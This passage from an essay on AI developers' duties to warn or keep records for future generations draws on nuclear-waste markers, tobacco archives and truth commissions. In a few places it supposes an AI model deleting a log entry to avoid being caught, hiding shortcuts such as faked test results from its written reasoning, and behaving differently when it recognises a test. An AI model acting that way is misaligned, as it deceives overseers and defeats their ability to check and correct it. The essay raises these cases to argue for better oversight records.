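| Duty and its breach | Would the same people exist either way? | No-Difference View | Threshold harm | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the system: the developer releases it despite serious dangers | No, after a few generations | The release is as wrong as if it were worse for later people, but it need not wrong any of them in particular | It harms people whom it leaves below the threshold | Kumar's argument implies that it wrongs those at risk; Katz's and Martin's objections cast doubt on this |
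| Publishing a warning: the developer suppresses it | Probably not, if the warning would have changed policy; mostly yes, if it was for later readers | The objection is equally strong in both cases | Silence harms people whom the danger then leaves below the threshold | Silence wrongs those at risk, though this is in dispute if they owe their existence to it |
| Keeping a sealed record: the developer destroys it | Mostly yes at first, but less surely as decades pass | The objection is the ordinary one, that the loss is worse for people who needed the record | The loss harms people who fall below the threshold because of it, but not those who are merely curious | Destroying it wrongs people whom it exposes to an unjustified risk, even if no accident follows |

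## Whether warnings can reach distant people: the evidence from nuclear waste

AI developers can owe a warning to people born long after a danger began only if a warning could reach them. Nuclear engineers have worked for more than forty years on how to warn such people, because some nuclear waste will stay dangerous for longer than any state has lasted. Their warnings have not yet been tested over such long periods, so nobody can be sure they will work. Experts have estimated the odds, but a regulator has questioned some of the estimates, and people still disagree about whether to leave a warning at all.

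### Priests and cats

In 1980 the US Department of Energy convened the Human Interference Task Force, a group of specialists, to find ways to stop future people from accidentally digging into nuclear waste. The linguist Thomas Sebeok proposed an "atomic priesthood" whose members would choose their own successors, pass on what they knew about the waste, and use rituals and legends to keep everyone else away.

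A German journal of semiotics, the study of signs, then asked how to tell people about the waste over the next 10,000 years. Françoise Bastide and Paolo Fabbri suggested that scientists could breed cats that changed colour near radiation. Fairy tales and songs would teach people to leave any place where a cat changed colour.

Stories can last a very long time. According to Scientific American's *The mind-bending challenge of warning future humans about nuclear waste*, Aboriginal Australian accounts of volcanic eruptions match geological evidence that is nearly 37,000 years old. However, nobody can count the stories that people forgot, so a few surviving ones are weak evidence of how likely a new story is to last.

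The priesthood is also morally troubling because it would protect people by deceiving them. A farmer who avoided a field because he thought it was cursed would be safer, but nobody would have told him what was buried there. If he had a claim to disclosure, the priests would violate it even if their legends kept him safe.

### Two designs for a site in New Mexico

The most detailed attempt to design a nuclear warning was for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a bed of salt about 650 metres under the New Mexico desert. It stores waste from making nuclear weapons, such as contaminated tools, gloves and rags. US rules required the Department of Energy to mark the site with the most permanent markers and records practicable, and to consider the next 10,000 years. The rules allowed the department to assume active controls, such as guards, for only the first 100 years.

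According to *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993), Sandia National Laboratories began the task by asking four teams of experts to consider who might live near the site in future and how those people might break into it. The possibilities the teams raised included drilling for oil or water, archaeology, and a deep tunnel between two cities.

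Sandia then divided thirteen other experts into two teams, which worked separately on markers. Team A included an architect, an archaeologist and two linguists, and Team B included two anthropologists and an artist. Each team also had an astronomer, because astronomers had already thought about sending messages to unknown beings in space. Sandia told the teams to ignore cost.

Both teams started from a scale of messages that David Givens, an anthropologist on Team B, had devised in 1982. Team A expanded it to five levels.

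| Level | Message | Where Team A would put it |
|---|---|---|
| I | People made something here | Huge, jagged banks of earth around the site |
| II | It is dangerous | Stone walls inside the banks, in about seven languages |
| III | What is here, who left it, when and why | The same walls, in several languages |
| IV | A longer account, with maps, a star chart and a periodic table | Five stone-lined rooms, four of them inside the banks |
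| V | The complete official record | Archives elsewhere |

The levels are meant to let a visitor who understands only part of the message still learn something useful. Someone who could not read would see that people had built the banks. A scholar could compare the star chart with the night sky and work out roughly how long ago the site closed. Having the same text in several languages might help her decipher one she did not know, as the Rosetta Stone helped scholars read Egyptian. Team A left a blank space on each wall so that later people could add a translation in their own language.

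The teams disagreed about whether the site itself should feel threatening. Team A believed that all people react similarly to certain landscapes, so it wanted jagged shapes and an empty centre to make visitors uneasy. It also wanted pictures of faces showing horror and sickness. The report's wording for this mood became famous, including the line "This place is not a place of honor".

Team B preferred a plain, functional site with the most detailed information in the middle. The team relied heavily on pictographs, simple drawings that tell a story. Team A distrusted these because people today can recognise the animals in cave paintings without knowing what the painters meant.

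Both teams insisted on telling the truth. Team B wrote, "All people have the right to know the potential impacts of their actions." It also worried that readers who caught one false statement might disbelieve the rest. For the same reason, it wanted to mark only the ground directly above the waste, not the whole sixteen square miles the government had set aside. Someone who drilled at the edge of a larger marked area and found nothing unusual might ignore the markers in the middle.

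Much of the remaining design work aimed to prevent theft. The teams chose cheap materials that nobody would want to recycle, and Team A proposed irregular blocks that would be awkward to build with. The entrance to each of its rooms would be large enough for a person but too small for anyone to carry an intact slab out.

### What the experts expected

No experiment can show how people will read a sign in 10,000 years, so Sandia asked the teams to estimate how well their own designs would work. They estimated the chance that the markers would survive and, if they did, the chance that people about to dig or drill would interpret them correctly. The estimates varied with the intruders' purpose and with whether their technology was simpler than today's, similar or more advanced.

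The members of Team A answered individually, while Team B agreed on a single set of figures. The table gives the product of the two estimates for people drilling for water. From Team A, it includes the architect Michael Brill, one of the more hopeful members, and the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan, one of the less hopeful.

| Whose estimate | After 500 years, with today's technology | After 10,000 years, with today's technology | After 10,000 years, with simpler technology |
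|---|---|---|---|
| Brill | 93% | 48% | 40% |
| Sullivan | 81% | 28% | Under 1% |
| Team B | 81% | 48% | 12% |

Sullivan's lowest figure was a 1% chance that people drilling for water in a society with simple technology would understand the markers. He was much more confident that the markers would last, giving them a 70% chance of surviving 10,000 years in such a society. But these people would also find it hard to drill through 650 metres of rock and salt. Team A thought that a society with early medieval technology would have little need of markers, because it would be unlikely to reach the waste.

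The experts disagreed even about whether advanced technology would help the markers survive. Team A generally thought markers would last better in a simpler society, since an advanced one might be able to remove them. Team B gave them an 85% chance of lasting 10,000 years in an advanced society and only a 40% chance in a simpler one. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust, especially since each team was rating its own design. The more useful finding is that everyone was much more confident in the markers over 500 years than over 10,000.

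Sandia asked the teams to estimate how many people would obey a warning they had understood, but neither team did. Team A argued that its task was to prevent accidental intrusion, and that anyone who understood the message and drilled anyway would be intruding on purpose. Scanlon similarly thinks that a walker who reads a sign and enters the field has chosen to run the risk.

But the driller may not be the only person at risk. According to Team A's draft message, a borehole could let salt water wash through the waste and carry it up to people's drinking water. Those people might never have seen the markers and would have had no say in the driller's choice.

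### The plan and its regulator

The Department of Energy used the panel's work to draw up a more modest plan, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed before the site opened. In place of Team A's jagged earthworks, it proposed a plain rectangular bank ten metres high. EPA's *CARD No. 43 Passive Institutional Controls* (1998) lists the other parts:

- sixteen granite monuments just inside the bank and thirty-two more around the edge of the government's land
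- several thousand small markers under the soil, where a drilling crew preparing the ground would probably turn some up
- an open-air information centre and two buried rooms with detailed messages
- magnets and radar reflectors inside the bank, so that surveyors would notice something odd from the air

The messages would be in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Navajo.

The department estimated the cost at $75 million in the dollars of the time. EPA calculated that the bank and monuments alone would cost about $68 million, so it thought the department's total was probably too low. It also telephoned two of the quarries the department had consulted. They said the enormous two-piece monuments would be difficult to make with existing equipment, and that making them in five pieces would be more practical.

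The department planned to build the markers between 2090 and 2093, after decades of testing. EPA saw little reason to wait that long. Its authority over WIPP would last only while the plant was operating, which EPA then expected to be 35 to 40 years, so it couldn't make the department build anything in 2090. When EPA approved the site in 1998, one of its conditions was a revised schedule for the markers.

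The U.S. Department of Energy's 2004 *Permanent Markers Implementation Plan* keeps the combination of markers and long-term records and adds what the department calls "awareness triggers". EPA periodically reviews whether the plant still meets the agency's rules. The latest review is the 2026 recertification.

EPA and the department also disagreed about how much the safety calculations should rely on the markers. Under EPA's rules, the department could ask to assume that warnings would make accidental drilling less likely for up to about 700 years after closure. The department asked to treat the warnings as 99% effective from year 100 to year 700.

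To get this figure, the department looked at drilling records from the oil region around the site. It found about five wells in the wrong place out of 429,000, or roughly one in 86,000. It then raised the assumed failure rate to one in a hundred to be cautious.

EPA was not persuaded by the department's conclusion that people in the oil industry would almost certainly understand the warnings in 700 years. The department had assumed they would still read today's English, but EPA pointed out that few people today can read the English of a thousand years ago. EPA thought a worker who found a marker would probably tell a manager, who might find an expert to translate it, but that this was by no means certain.

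There was also evidence that officials could lose track of a hazard much sooner. In 1978 the department bought a lease near the site to stop private companies from drilling there, but in 1996 somebody drilled a well on it. This case didn't test whether markers and records last for centuries, but it showed that government control of land, which the department treated as virtually certain to work, could fail within eighteen years.

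EPA refused to let the department assume that warnings would reduce drilling at all, as EPA official Thomas Peake recounts in *Perspective on Passive Institutional Controls at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*. The department must warn later people and also show that the site meets the safety limits even if the warnings do nothing. EPA still required markers because nobody can predict the next 10,000 years well, and markers may help if the calculations turn out to be wrong.

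### Warnings that people have had time to ignore

Japan has much older warnings, which people have already had the chance to heed or ignore. Hundreds of stones along its coast commemorate past tsunamis, and some tell people what to do about the next one. Tondel and Lindahl (2019), in *Intergenerational Ethical Issues and Communication Related to High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories*, quote a stone in the hamlet of Aneyoshi that tells people not to build homes below it. The residents obeyed, and when the March 2011 tsunami stopped about 100 metres short of the stone, the houses above it survived.

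Aneyoshi is famous because its warning worked, so it is a poor guide to how often such warnings work. Tondel and Lindahl write that people ignored most of the tsunami stones and built near the shore, and that later waves washed some of the stones away. They suggest that people ignored the stones because large tsunamis are too rare and memories too short.

The people who ignored the tsunami stones had advantages that a future driller in New Mexico may not have. Many could read the language, and they knew that tsunamis were real. But living near the sea was probably convenient every day, and the next great wave might not come for a century. The Sandia teams left out this problem when they declined to estimate whether people would obey the warnings.

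Even the warning stones that people ignored may have been worth putting up. If people owe later generations only a serious effort to warn them, those who put up the stones did what they owed, even though many of their descendants drowned.

The warning at Aneyoshi was also easy to follow. A family that built its house above the stone had mostly complied, and did not have to make the same decision again every day. A warning that requires constant care is much harder to heed.

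Another way to guard against forgetting is to have people maintain the warning. In 1855, a year after a tsunami, survivors in Osaka put up a stone and used its inscription to ask people to fill in the letters with black ink from time to time. Anyone who does this has to look closely at the words, and has a reason to tell their children about them.

### From monuments to files

The Osaka stone combines two ways of reaching later people that the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB) describes in *Preservation of information*. In direct transmission, someone leaves a message for the distant future and hopes its readers will understand it without help. In gradual transmission, people hand the information on, for example through archives, and can explain or translate it as they go. The WIPP monuments rely mostly on direct transmission, but nuclear agencies have since put more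 effort into gradual transmission.

In 2011 the Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development began an international initiative on preserving records, knowledge and memory. Its final report, in 2019, grouped 35 methods under nine headings, including archives, markers, time capsules, laws, international agreements, education and art. The initiative's members did not expect any one method to last, so they recommended using many that overlap and refer to one another. For example, a marker could direct people to the archive, and a museum could direct visitors to both.

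Suppose a country uses four methods to preserve a warning, and each has a 30% chance of lasting a thousand years. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 76%. But a single war could burn the national archive and close the museum, so four copies in one capital city protect the warning much less than four copies in different countries.

The initiative also recommended two kinds of document. A Set of Essential Records contains the original papers that later people would need to understand a repository and make decisions about it. Tondel and Lindahl complain that the plans for this set assume it will be on paper and in English, and so are of little help over thousands of years. A Key Information File is a short summary, for general readers, of what the repository is and where to find the fuller records.

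Sweden has produced such a file for its repository at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. Thomas Keating and Anna Storm of Linköping University published it in 2025 as a 42-page booklet of essential information about the repository and its spent nuclear fuel. They want readers to "share, imagine, and renew" the information, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Document to preserve Swedish repository information across generations* (2025). This gives each generation a task, as does the instruction to ink the letters in Osaka.

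When the booklet came out, the plan was to keep it at the Swedish National Archives and, according to GPS Daily's *Highly radioactive nuclear waste how to keep it from oblivion*, in Memory of Mankind, an archive of ceramic tablets in an old Austrian salt mine. Scientific American reports that the archive's founder sends small tablets around the world, each with a map to the mine. The maps should help people find the archive if they have forgotten both it and the waste.

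SKB broke ground at Forsmark in January 2025. It expects to start placing waste there in the 2030s and to finish extending the repository in the 2080s, according to SKB's *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository*. In 2026 the file therefore describes a repository that is under construction and holds no waste. Somebody will have to revise it when the waste arrives and again when SKB seals the site around 2090.

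Tondel and Lindahl explain that SKB will cease to exist once it has sealed the repository, and that the Swedish government will then take over responsibility for the site. SKB will be unable to revise the information after that, and will have looked after it for only a tiny part of the 100,000 years that the waste needs to stay isolated. Because the company's end is planned, everyone already knows who is supposed to take over.

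### Close and remote future generations

A file that people keep renewing is useful as long as they remember why it matters. Once they forget, they will not know to look for the file, but they may still benefit from a marker that is hard to miss. In 2016 the philosopher Céline Kermisch argued that discussions of nuclear waste should distinguish close future generations, who still remember the waste and where it lies, from remote future generations, who have lost that memory.

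A generation is close or remote depending on whether it still knows about the site, not on how many years away it is. People in the year 3000 who still visited the site every spring would be closer than people in 2300 who had lost every record. According to Scientific American, the Canadian organisation responsible for nuclear waste assumed in 2017 that records, markers and people's memories would prevent accidental intrusion for at least 300 years, but made no such assumption about later periods.

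Kermisch considered two things the living might owe future people, protection from the waste and respect for their choices. Some countries keep their waste retrievable, so later people can get it out again. A close generation might use this freedom to repair a leaking container or to extract fuel. A remote generation that has never heard of the waste cannot decide to retrieve it, and is more likely to dig it up by accident if it is easy to reach. Kermisch concluded that retrievability has fewer benefits than people usually assume. The French law that keeps Cigéo reversible for at least a century, for example, gives a choice only to generations that still know about the repository.

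Her distinction also suggests that the living can owe a close generation accurate, up-to-date information, because somebody can hand it over and answer questions. Nobody can guarantee a remote generation any knowledge of the waste, but the living can bury it so deep that it is unlikely to hurt people who don't know about it, and can leave markers in case those people dig.

Living people also have some influence over whether later people will remember a hazard. If a company destroys the only records of one, people who would have remembered it may have no idea it exists.

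### Whether it would be better to forget

Two of the four teams that imagined WIPP's future advised against marking the site, because markers might attract curious visitors. This worry has precedents. Robbers and archaeologists entered Egyptian tombs despite the curses against anyone who disturbed them. The Björketorp stone in Sweden, which is around 1,300 years old, bears a runic curse of treacherous death on anyone who destroys it. Tondel and Lindahl think the curse encouraged people to dig there for treasure.

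The people who carved the tomb curses had a harder task than the designers at WIPP, because readers had good reasons to disbelieve them. Pharaohs were buried with treasure, and the crocodiles threatened in the curses did not appear when someone opened a tomb. A true warning that explains how the danger works may have a better chance of being believed. But visitors would first have to understand the explanation, and a huge monument would attract attention even if they didn't.

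Whether markers reduce the risk of intrusion depends on how likely people are to drill into the site without them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of someone drilling into an unmarked site by accident. Markers halve that chance but add a 3% chance that somebody digs out of curiosity. The total chance of intrusion falls to 8%, so the markers are worthwhile. At a site where the chance of an accident was only 1%, the same markers would raise the total to 3.5%.

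WIPP is more like the first site. Team B pointed out that companies already mining and producing oil nearby might well drill there whether or not anything attracted them. Finland's repository, Onkalo, is more like the second. It lies in granite with nothing miners are likely to want, and the Finns designed it to stay safe without monuments after everyone has forgotten it. They expect to seal it in the 2120s.

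But designing a site so that people can safely forget it doesn't mean wanting them to forget. If a container leaked, people who knew about the repository could work out why they were falling ill. In its draft message for WIPP, Team A tells readers who notice unusual sickness in the region to check for unsealed boreholes and old shafts. Tondel and Lindahl report that international advisers on nuclear waste and radiation recommend sealing a repository and also keeping full technical information about it in an archive.

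Team A also objected to silence on moral grounds. It thought that people have a right to understand, as far as possible, the forces that might profoundly affect their lives. On this view, a company that kept quiet because later people might behave foolishly would be treating them like children. The objection is good if those people could use the information, but weaker if silence would make them safer and they would want silence if they could be asked.

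Another objection to markers is that the money could help people alive now. A government could pay for many vaccinations with $75 million, and it would know within a few years whether they had worked. The benefits of granite monuments are much less certain, and the EPA does not count them when it decides whether the site is safe enough.

The usual answer is that those who profit from a hazard should pay to make it safe. Swedish law requires the companies that run nuclear power plants to pay the full cost of disposing of their waste. If warning later people is part of what they owe for creating the danger, the money can't go to vaccinations instead, just as a landowner may not leave a man-trap unmarked and give the price of a sign to charity.

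This answer fits WIPP less well, because if the department builds its markers in the 2090s, taxpayers who had no part in making the weapons will pay for them. The objection is also much stronger against monuments than against files, since a 42-page booklet costs very little and living people can read it too.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear evidence weakens the common excuse that nobody could possibly warn future people. The woman born in 2060 would be reading the warning only fifty-eight years after the 2027 model launched. For the first 200 years after WIPP closes, every member of Team A put the chance that the markers would survive at 90% or higher, and the chance that intruders would understand them at 80% or higher. They may have been too optimistic, but a developer would need much better reasons than Team A had for its estimates to conclude that warning someone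 sixty years away was hopeless.

EPA's refusal to give credit for markers should also apply to AI. Publishing clear warnings should not entitle a developer to release a riskier model. Like the Department of Energy, the developer should have to show that its model is safe enough even if nobody reads the warnings. Team B's advice not to mark too large an area should apply too. If developers attached equally alarming notices to every model, the people running a water plant would soon stop reading them.

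However, the WIPP teams knew where to put their warning, because anyone who drills into the waste has to do it at one site in New Mexico. An AI model has no such site, because people can copy its weights and run them anywhere. A developer could include a warning with the files, but someone who copied the model could leave it out, and the people drinking the water would not see the files anyway.

Nuclear waste is also much easier to describe than the risks of AI. Physicists know how fast plutonium decays, so Team A could write that after 10,000 years the waste would be no more hazardous than the ore it came from. AI developers cannot predict their models' dangers nearly as well, as Anthropic found when it had to raise its own risk rating.

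The advice for nuclear waste is also simple, since the waste is unlikely to hurt anyone who leaves it alone. Engineers at a water plant with faulty software cannot leave it alone if the town needs water. They need to know what the fault is, how to test for it and what they can safely replace. A warning to them would have to be more like a repair manual than a sign, and a mistake in it could do harm.

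The Department of Energy gave itself five years just to test whether people understood its messages. That is reasonable for waste that will stay in the same salt for thousands of years. AI developers can replace their models within months, so by the end of such a test the model might be out of service or running in places the warning's writers had never considered. A warning about AI would have to go out sooner and in rougher form, and somebody would have to keep correcting it.

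One advantage of the shorter timescale is that most of the people a model from 2027 could hurt will speak a language that someone alive today could understand. But they could quickly become a remote generation in Kermisch's sense, because an old model can go on running inside other software without anyone noticing, whereas waste leaves behind a mine and a fenced-off piece of desert.

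## Whether the duty is to warn or to keep a record

Suppose that in 2080 the 2027 model is still running in a water plant, and a fault in it makes the woman born in 2060 ill. Engineers trace the fault and remove every remaining copy of the model. By 2085 a warning can no longer protect her, but she still has good reasons to ask what the developer knew. She may want compensation, or to know whether anyone at the company behaved badly. The engineers will want to know how the fault got past the testers, so that they can catch the next one.

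Later people could therefore use disclosure to avoid a continuing danger, obtain redress, judge those responsible, or learn. Only the first use requires a warning. The people running a water plant will not search a million test logs in case one concerns their software, so somebody who knows about the fault has to tell them. A record can help here too, though more slowly. Once people start falling ill, engineers can search the old logs for behaviour that nobody in 2027 recognised as dangerous.

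A warning can even make redress harder to get. The woman would usually have to prove that the model caused her illness and that the developer was at fault. If the developer had warned the plant's owners, it could blame them for carrying on. The test logs and the testers' memo would help her far more, because they show what the developer knew before the launch.

To judge the managers fairly, she would need to know what they had read, what else they could have done and why they didn't do it. A warning contains almost none of that. The record might also clear them, if they had good reason to think the deleted log entry was a quirk of the simulated office.

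To learn from past launches, engineers also need records of the ones that went well. If engineers in 2085 have files only on models that caused accidents, and most of those files contain memos from worried testers, they can't tell whether such memos predict accidents or whether testers write them about every model.

These purposes also differ in whether the developer could owe disclosure to her in particular. If the developer wronged her, she can plausibly demand an explanation and the evidence she needs for redress. An engineer in another country, whom the model never affected, could learn just as much from the same file, but it is hard to see how the developer would wrong him by not keeping it. A duty to keep records for learning therefore looks undirected. It is also the broadest of these duties, since it covers launches that hurt nobody.

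### What the tobacco papers revealed

American cigarette packs have carried a health warning since 1966, but the public could not read the tobacco companies' internal files for almost thirty years after that. The consequences of the files' release are good evidence of what a record can add to a warning.

In May 1994 an anonymous sender known as "Mr. Butts" sent Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), about 4,000 pages of secret papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The company responded by releasing a similar number of pages. Glantz (2021) recalls in *Tobacco documents* that those pages filled gaps in the leaked set and made the story more damning. The company also sued to have the leaked papers removed from the university's library but lost, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

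Minnesota and other states sued the tobacco industry over the cost of treating smokers. At its attorney general's insistence, Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the companies to place the papers they had handed over for the case in two public depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England. A settlement with forty-six other states that year also required the main American companies to publish their papers online.

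By September 2021 the tobacco collection held 92,553,761 pages in about 15 million documents. Glantz counted 1,033 papers, news stories, government reports and books that drew on the documents. He reports in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public* that the collection has since grown to 20 million documents, mainly because the library added 4.9 million from the e-cigarette company Juul.

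The papers showed that the companies knew smoking was hazardous and addictive while they publicly said the opposite, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008). In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had deceived the American public for more than fifty years. She found "overwhelming evidence" for most of the government's allegations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, but she was not persuaded that the companies had deliberately kept safer cigarettes off the market.

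Later readers found information that had little to do with the original lawsuits. *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco* describes how the researchers Lee and Collin compared British American Tobacco's internal sales figures for China with official figures for legal imports. The large gap between them suggested smuggling, which the company's staff called "transit" trade. Data on smuggling are hard to find in other public sources, and even a frank health warning would not have mentioned the smuggling.

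Some of the gaps in the archive are deliberate. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the groups through which the companies coordinated their lobbying, treats its findings as conservative because the industry had a history of destroying documents. Companies also withheld documents as trade secrets or as preparation for lawsuits. *Tobacco Company Efforts*, which examines how the industry tried to influence a scientific report on less harmful products, says that the documents alone could not prove that the companies' presentations had changed the report. A company's files are better evidence of what its staff knew and tried to do than of what effect those efforts had.

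The size of the archive is also a problem. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris, began with broad searches for phrases such as "nicotine addiction" that returned more than 40,000 results. A member of the public looking into an old AI model would need an index and a short guide, like the Key Information File for Sweden's nuclear waste.

People are still using these files decades after the leak. UCSF's library now covers other industries, including opioids and chemicals, and Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* counts 20 academic articles that cited the library's documents that year. But the tobacco companies did not keep their papers for posterity. The public can read them because somebody leaked a box and an attorney general insisted on getting the rest. A developer whose model never led to a large lawsuit might leave no comparable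 record.

### A right to the truth

Human rights lawyers have developed a more principled basis for keeping records. In 2005 the American lawyer Diane Orentlicher updated a set of United Nations principles for combating impunity, the failure to hold people responsible for serious crimes. Under these principles, which are guidance rather than a treaty, every people has a right to know the truth about past atrocities and why they happened. Victims and their families have a right to know what happened whether or not anyone goes to court. States must therefore preserve archives and prevent anyone from destroying or hiding them.

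A right to the truth held by a people can suit later generations surprisingly well, because a people outlives its members. Herstein doubted that everyone alive in 2060 could hold a right as a group, since they have so little in common. But Argentines, for example, share a history that includes the dictatorship of the 1970s, and an Argentine born in 2060 will share it too. If the right belongs to the people as a whole, she can ask about events before her birth without anyone having to show that she had rights at the time.

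However, the principles concern crimes such as torture, forced disappearance and genocide, and the launch of an AI model in 2027 would probably be lawful. Unlike a torturer, a developer has good reasons to keep some files private, such as protecting trade secrets and the privacy of its staff. If the launch harmed nobody, no victims could ask for the truth. The principles would apply directly if a group used AI to seize power and imprison its opponents, since the developer's files might then be evidence of those crimes. They do not by themselves give anyone a right to the files on an ordinary launch.

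The tobacco case suggests why part of the rule should extend further. Selling cigarettes was lawful, but the companies' own files helped to show that they had sold them fraudulently. If companies are allowed to destroy records of anything that looks lawful at the time, they can destroy evidence that it was unlawful. This is a good argument for a duty to preserve records, but a much weaker one for giving others a right to read them. A developer could keep its files closed until an accident, a court case or the passage of time gave someone a good reason to open them.

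The duty to keep records presumably depends on the stakes, so the same argument would not require every bakery to keep its minutes for a century. Few companies make decisions that could seriously harm large numbers of strangers, and those that do can afford to store their records.

### What a reader in 2060 would need

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to reassure investors and governments.

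Someone who read only this announcement in 2060 would know that OpenAI had seen a danger and taken a precaution, but could not tell whether the precaution was reasonable. To judge that, she would need at least the following.

| What to keep | What she could find out from it |
|---|---|
| Raw evaluation results, including failed and discarded runs | Whether "critical" was a clear result or a close call, and how hard the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities |
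| The threshold in force that day, with earlier versions | What "critical" meant, and whether the company had recently changed the rule |
| The decision rationale | Why managers thought that restricting access was enough, and what else they considered |
| Dissent, with any replies | Whether anyone objected, on what evidence, and who overruled them |
| A list of what the company withheld, from whom and why | Which gaps are deliberate, and when someone should review them |

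The threshold is easy to overlook because everyone at the company knows it. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved "critical" for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Companies revise these frameworks, so a reader who found the wrong version could easily misjudge the decision.

Developers already publish part of what a future reader would need. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, is more than ninety pages long and has sections on thresholds, outside testing and the key assumptions behind its conclusions. This is much better than a press release, but it is still the developer's own summary, and a reader who wants to check it needs the evidence behind it.

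Dissent is probably the hardest part to preserve. A file with no objections may mean that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to write an objection down. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of awkward knowledge. A file full of completed checklists could therefore mislead later readers. A partial remedy would be to require each senior reviewer to sign a statement that they agree with the launch or explain why they do not.

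### The model's own account

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A reader in 2060 might consider this reasoning the most valuable part of the record, because it seems to show what the model was trying to do. If the 2027 model had written that it was deleting the log entry to avoid being caught, she might take that as proof of its intent.

Training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as faking a test result. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them. Someone who had only the written reasoning would see fewer mentions of shortcuts either way, and might well conclude that the model had improved.

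Anthropic has run this risk at least twice. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (2026), the company accidentally trained against the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. The reasoning from the other 92% may also be unreliable, because a model can carry a habit from some episodes into others.

A record should therefore explain how the developer treated the model's reasoning during training, including any accidents. It should also contain a separate log of the model's actions that the model could not edit. If a second copy of the log shows that the 2027 model deleted an entry, that is still good evidence even if the model mentioned only routine tidying in its reasoning.

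A model's written reasoning is still worth keeping, because a plan in it to deceive testers would be strong evidence of a problem. Finding nothing of the kind is only weak evidence that there was no problem.

### Running the old model again

A developer can also keep the model's weights. Engineers in 2060 could then repeat the simulated office test on the 2027 model a thousand times, with variations that the original testers had no time to try. They might also have better ways of examining what goes on inside a model.

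Sports authorities keep athletes' samples for a similar reason. Anti-doping rules let them retest a sample for up to ten years. When the International Olympic Committee retested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games with better methods, it caught more than a hundred athletes who had previously passed. It could not have caught them if it had kept only the original test results.

However, the engineers would need more than the weights. Without the software that ran the model, the developer's instructions, and the filters that blocked some of its answers, they would be testing a different product. A model's behaviour also varies between runs, so if it did not delete the entry again, that would not prove it never had. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, a possibility that has its own section in Google's Argon report. A simulated office that engineers built from scratch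 in 2060 might contain mistakes that revealed it was a test, so the developer should keep the original test as well.

Weights also contain no record of what the managers knew. They would help the woman show that the model was faulty, but she would need the memo to show that the company had been told.

### Fear of lawsuits

A common objection to keeping such records is that people write less candidly if they expect lawyers to read what they write. The testers of 2027 might call their managers instead of sending a memo, and the file would then contain only bland documents.

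Tobacco's history suggests that this fear is realistic. *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes Judge Kessler's finding that the companies suppressed research and destroyed documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. According to a Justice Department summary, the court also partly granted a request for sanctions against Philip Morris over destroyed evidence, and faulted eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level".

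But if companies with something to hide destroy their papers when they can, that is a better reason for the law to make some records compulsory than for dangerous industries to keep fewer. Computers also write test logs automatically, so fear of a lawsuit can't change what the logs record, although it can tempt a manager to delete them.

Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation protects companies. They cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers which found that nuclear operators could significantly reduce their legal exposure by documenting how they managed risk. That should reassure a developer that made a careful decision. But a developer that overruled a good memo for a bad reason would be legally safer with no file at all, unless the law penalises it for not keeping one.

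Lawmakers could protect candid opinions without hiding the facts. In the United States, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a lawsuit for damages, but lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would let the woman read the testers' memo and use the test logs in court, but not use the memo as evidence. Some people might win less compensation under this rule so that others could learn from candid records. That tradeoff would not be worth making if the memo were the only evidence that the company knew.

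A promise of secrecy alone may not reassure anyone. Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that it would keep their recorded interviews closed until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting on a British request, demanded some of the recordings, and the courts made the college hand over part of them. A tester who knew about that case would want the law to protect the record's secrecy before writing down anything risky.

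### Other people's secrets

Logs may also contain private information about people who had nothing to do with the decision. The tobacco archive includes letters from ordinary consumers, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Frequently Asked Questions* has an answer for people surprised to find their names there. AI logs could be much more revealing, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts.

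Most of what the woman needs comes from tests, and a simulated office has no real people in it. The developer could keep its test logs and leave out users' conversations unless they concerned a particular incident. A custodian could remove the names from any conversations that were kept. Glantz thinks such redaction is practical on a large scale. Citing the UCSF library's experience, he argues that the US Justice Department should easily have been able to release properly redacted files on Jeffrey Epstein by December 2025.

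Removing names may not be enough, since readers in 2060 will probably have better tools for working out who wrote something. Delaying the release of the conversations is safer. The US government keeps individual census records closed for 72 years, by which time most of the adults in them have died. Under the same rule, users' conversations from 2027 would open in 2099, when the woman would be thirty-nine. That is a long wait for someone who fell ill at twenty, so a court would need the power to let her see relevant conversations earlier.

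### Announcing a danger and withholding the method

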